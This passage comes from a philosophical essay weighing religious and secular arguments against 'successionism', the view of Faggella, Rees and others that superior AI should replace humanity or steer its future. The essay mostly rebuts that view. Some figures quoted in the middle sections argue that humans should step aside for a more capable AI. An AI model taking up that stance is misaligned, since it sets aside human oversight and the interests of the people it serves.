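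Ross Douthat, a Catholic columnist, raised the subject with Thiel in a New York Times interview in June 2025. *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025) reprints the exchange. Douthat supposed that Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated long enough for Douthat to remark on it, then said the question contained many others. When Douthat asked outright whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes, but that he would also like people to "radically solve these problems".

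Thiel's pause is weak evidence for Heer's conclusion that he and other billionaires are sick of the human species. Thiel hopes for immortal bodies, and for someone with that hope the question is ambiguous, because the answer depends on whether the people in those bodies would belong to the human race. He told Douthat that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts and minds as well as their bodies, and pointed to Christian belief in the resurrection. The Colson Center, an evangelical organisation, replied that transhumanism is a Christian heresy.

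Thiel offers a theological defence in an interview in The American Conservative. He says that the word "nature" never occurs in the Old Testament, and that the idea of an eternal, unchanging nature is not Christian. He thinks Christians should instead complain that transhumanism isn't radical enough, because it would transform bodies and not souls.

He is right that the Hebrew Bible has no such word. But the bishops at Chalcedon relied on the idea to explain what Jesus has in common with everyone else, so a Christian who gives it up needs another explanation.

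The Incarnation therefore bears more directly on merging with machines than on having no children. If God joined the human family for good, descendants who no longer shared human nature would in a sense have left the family he joined. But the doctrine doesn't show at what point this would happen. Mortality cannot be the test, because Christians hope for eternal life. Having a machine part cannot be the test either, because someone with a pacemaker plainly still shares human nature.

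An essay in Commonweal recommends a habit instead of a test. It argues that people need a commitment to the goodness of bodily life before they can think usefully about human limits, and that Christians learn this commitment from the opening of John's Gospel. It contrasts this with Mike Treder's complaint that nature plays a "loathsome and cruel trick" by imprisoning the brain in a weak body. Someone with this commitment could accept many devices and still distrust a wish to be rid of the body. This is sensible advice for a patient choosing a treatment, though two people who are equally committed might still disagree about where to stop.

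### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who researches the AI market, organises symposia on what he calls a "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition, under which such a being would be cleverer than the whole human race, could do more and would be better at surviving, and would "(subsequently)" have greater moral value too. According to Wired's report on one symposium, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks advanced AI should aim at something so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it "determine the future path of life itself". Shapiro describes his view as being that humans have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside.

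Faggella doesn't welcome every machine. In January 2026 he and the writer Robert Wright discussed which succession scenarios to avoid (NonZero Newsletter, 2026). The doubtful part of his definition is the word "subsequently", which implies that moral value results from capability. A follower of Lee and George can accept that machine persons exist and still deny that one of them could be worth more than a single human being, let alone eight billion. Faggella might reply that believers already rank humans above pigs, so they can hardly object to a rank above humans. But Aquinas ranks angels above humans, and that doesn't entitle angels to take humanity's place.

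At a New York symposium in 2025, Faggella suggested that humanity is a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, and that something else might carry it further. This view makes people valuable for the consciousness they carry. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the same audience he wanted AI to be just a tool for humans. If machines were persons, Carson would be wrong too, since nobody may treat a person as just a tool. A believer could reject both views and say that humans and machine persons should live alongside each other.

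The cosmologist Martin Rees discussed succession on Faggella's podcast, in an episode titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside." The Trajectory's *Martin Rees* describes him as believing that humanity is just a stepping stone. Consciousness does give a being a claim on others, but if a family moves in next door, their being conscious is a reason not to harm them, not a reason to move out.

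A more careful successionist would accept what believers say about killing and dispossession, and propose that everyone stop having children. The successionist could say that nobody would suffer and that the Church already honours people who choose to have no children. Believers would then have to appeal to a duty of the whole species or to a role that God gave it. Leo XIV's statement that humanity must never be replaced commits Catholics to rejecting even a peaceful replacement, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that God gave humanity a role.

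### What a nonbeliever can take from the religious case

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that when citizens of different faiths decide on basic laws together, they should be able to justify those laws by public reason, meaning reasons that other free and equal citizens could reasonably accept. He later added that people may use religious arguments at any time, provided that in due course they also offer adequate public ones.

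A law against letting machines kill people or rule them permanently would easily pass the test of public reason, because the objection to a ruler that voters can never remove doesn't depend on theology. A law justified by the claim that God appointed humans to govern the earth would fail. If machine persons became citizens, the law would also have to be justifiable to them, and they might reasonably ask for evidence of that appointment. If people chose not to have children, a state that forced them to do so for the sake of the species would violate their freedom. Public reason therefore supports protecting existing people and any later generations, but not a duty to produce those generations.

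Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who was not religious, thought that secular people should help believers translate religious ideas into language that everyone can use. His favourite example was the image of God, which he thought philosophers had successfully translated into the equal dignity of all human beings.

In his speech *Faith and Knowledge* (2001), Habermas tried another translation, with genetic engineering in mind. In Genesis, God makes human beings and also makes them free. Because God is not a human being, his making them does not put any human above another. But if one person designed another's character to suit himself, the two would no longer be equals in the same way. Habermas said that people can understand this point without believing in a creator.

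Habermas's argument applies directly to machine persons, because engineers try to choose what their systems will want. A machine person might resent this, however kind its makers had been. That is a reason for caution about making machine persons at all, even if they are worth as much as humans, but it doesn't show that humanity must continue. Habermas admitted that translating religious ideas into secular terms can lose something, as when people replaced the idea of sin with the idea of guilt. If someone translates "God's stewards" as "trustees for future generations", the duty makes sense only if there will be future generations. The translation leaves out God, who could have objected if the trustees let humanity die out.

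Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, doubts that even the idea of equality can be restated in secular terms. In *God, Locke, and Equality* (2002), he argues that Locke's belief in human equality depended on his Christianity. Locke did not think that species have sharp natural boundaries, so he couldn't say that all humans are equal just because they are human. According to Waldron, Locke relied instead on the capacity for abstract thought, which enables even an uneducated person to work out that God exists and that they have duties to him. On this view, God has sent everyone who can reason that far into the world on his own business, and being cleverer than one's neighbour is unimportant by comparison.

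Waldron thinks it is hard to explain without God why the line should fall there, or why differences above it shouldn't matter. Rawls's comparison with points inside a circle shows how people could be equal despite their differences, but not why anyone should draw that circle rather than a smaller one. If Waldron is right, nonbelievers who appeal to equal worth to object to killing and dispossession are relying on a religious premise they reject.

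Nonbelievers could reply that they are surer of human equality than of any theory about its basis, just as people were sure that 2 + 2 = 4 long before anyone tried to prove it. This is a fair reply to someone who already believes in equality. It would be less useful against a successionist who proposes to rank minds by intelligence, because the successionist denies what the nonbeliever takes to be obvious. Locke had an answer to the successionist, but it covers any creature with enough reason to know God, so a machine person with that much reason would be our equal too.
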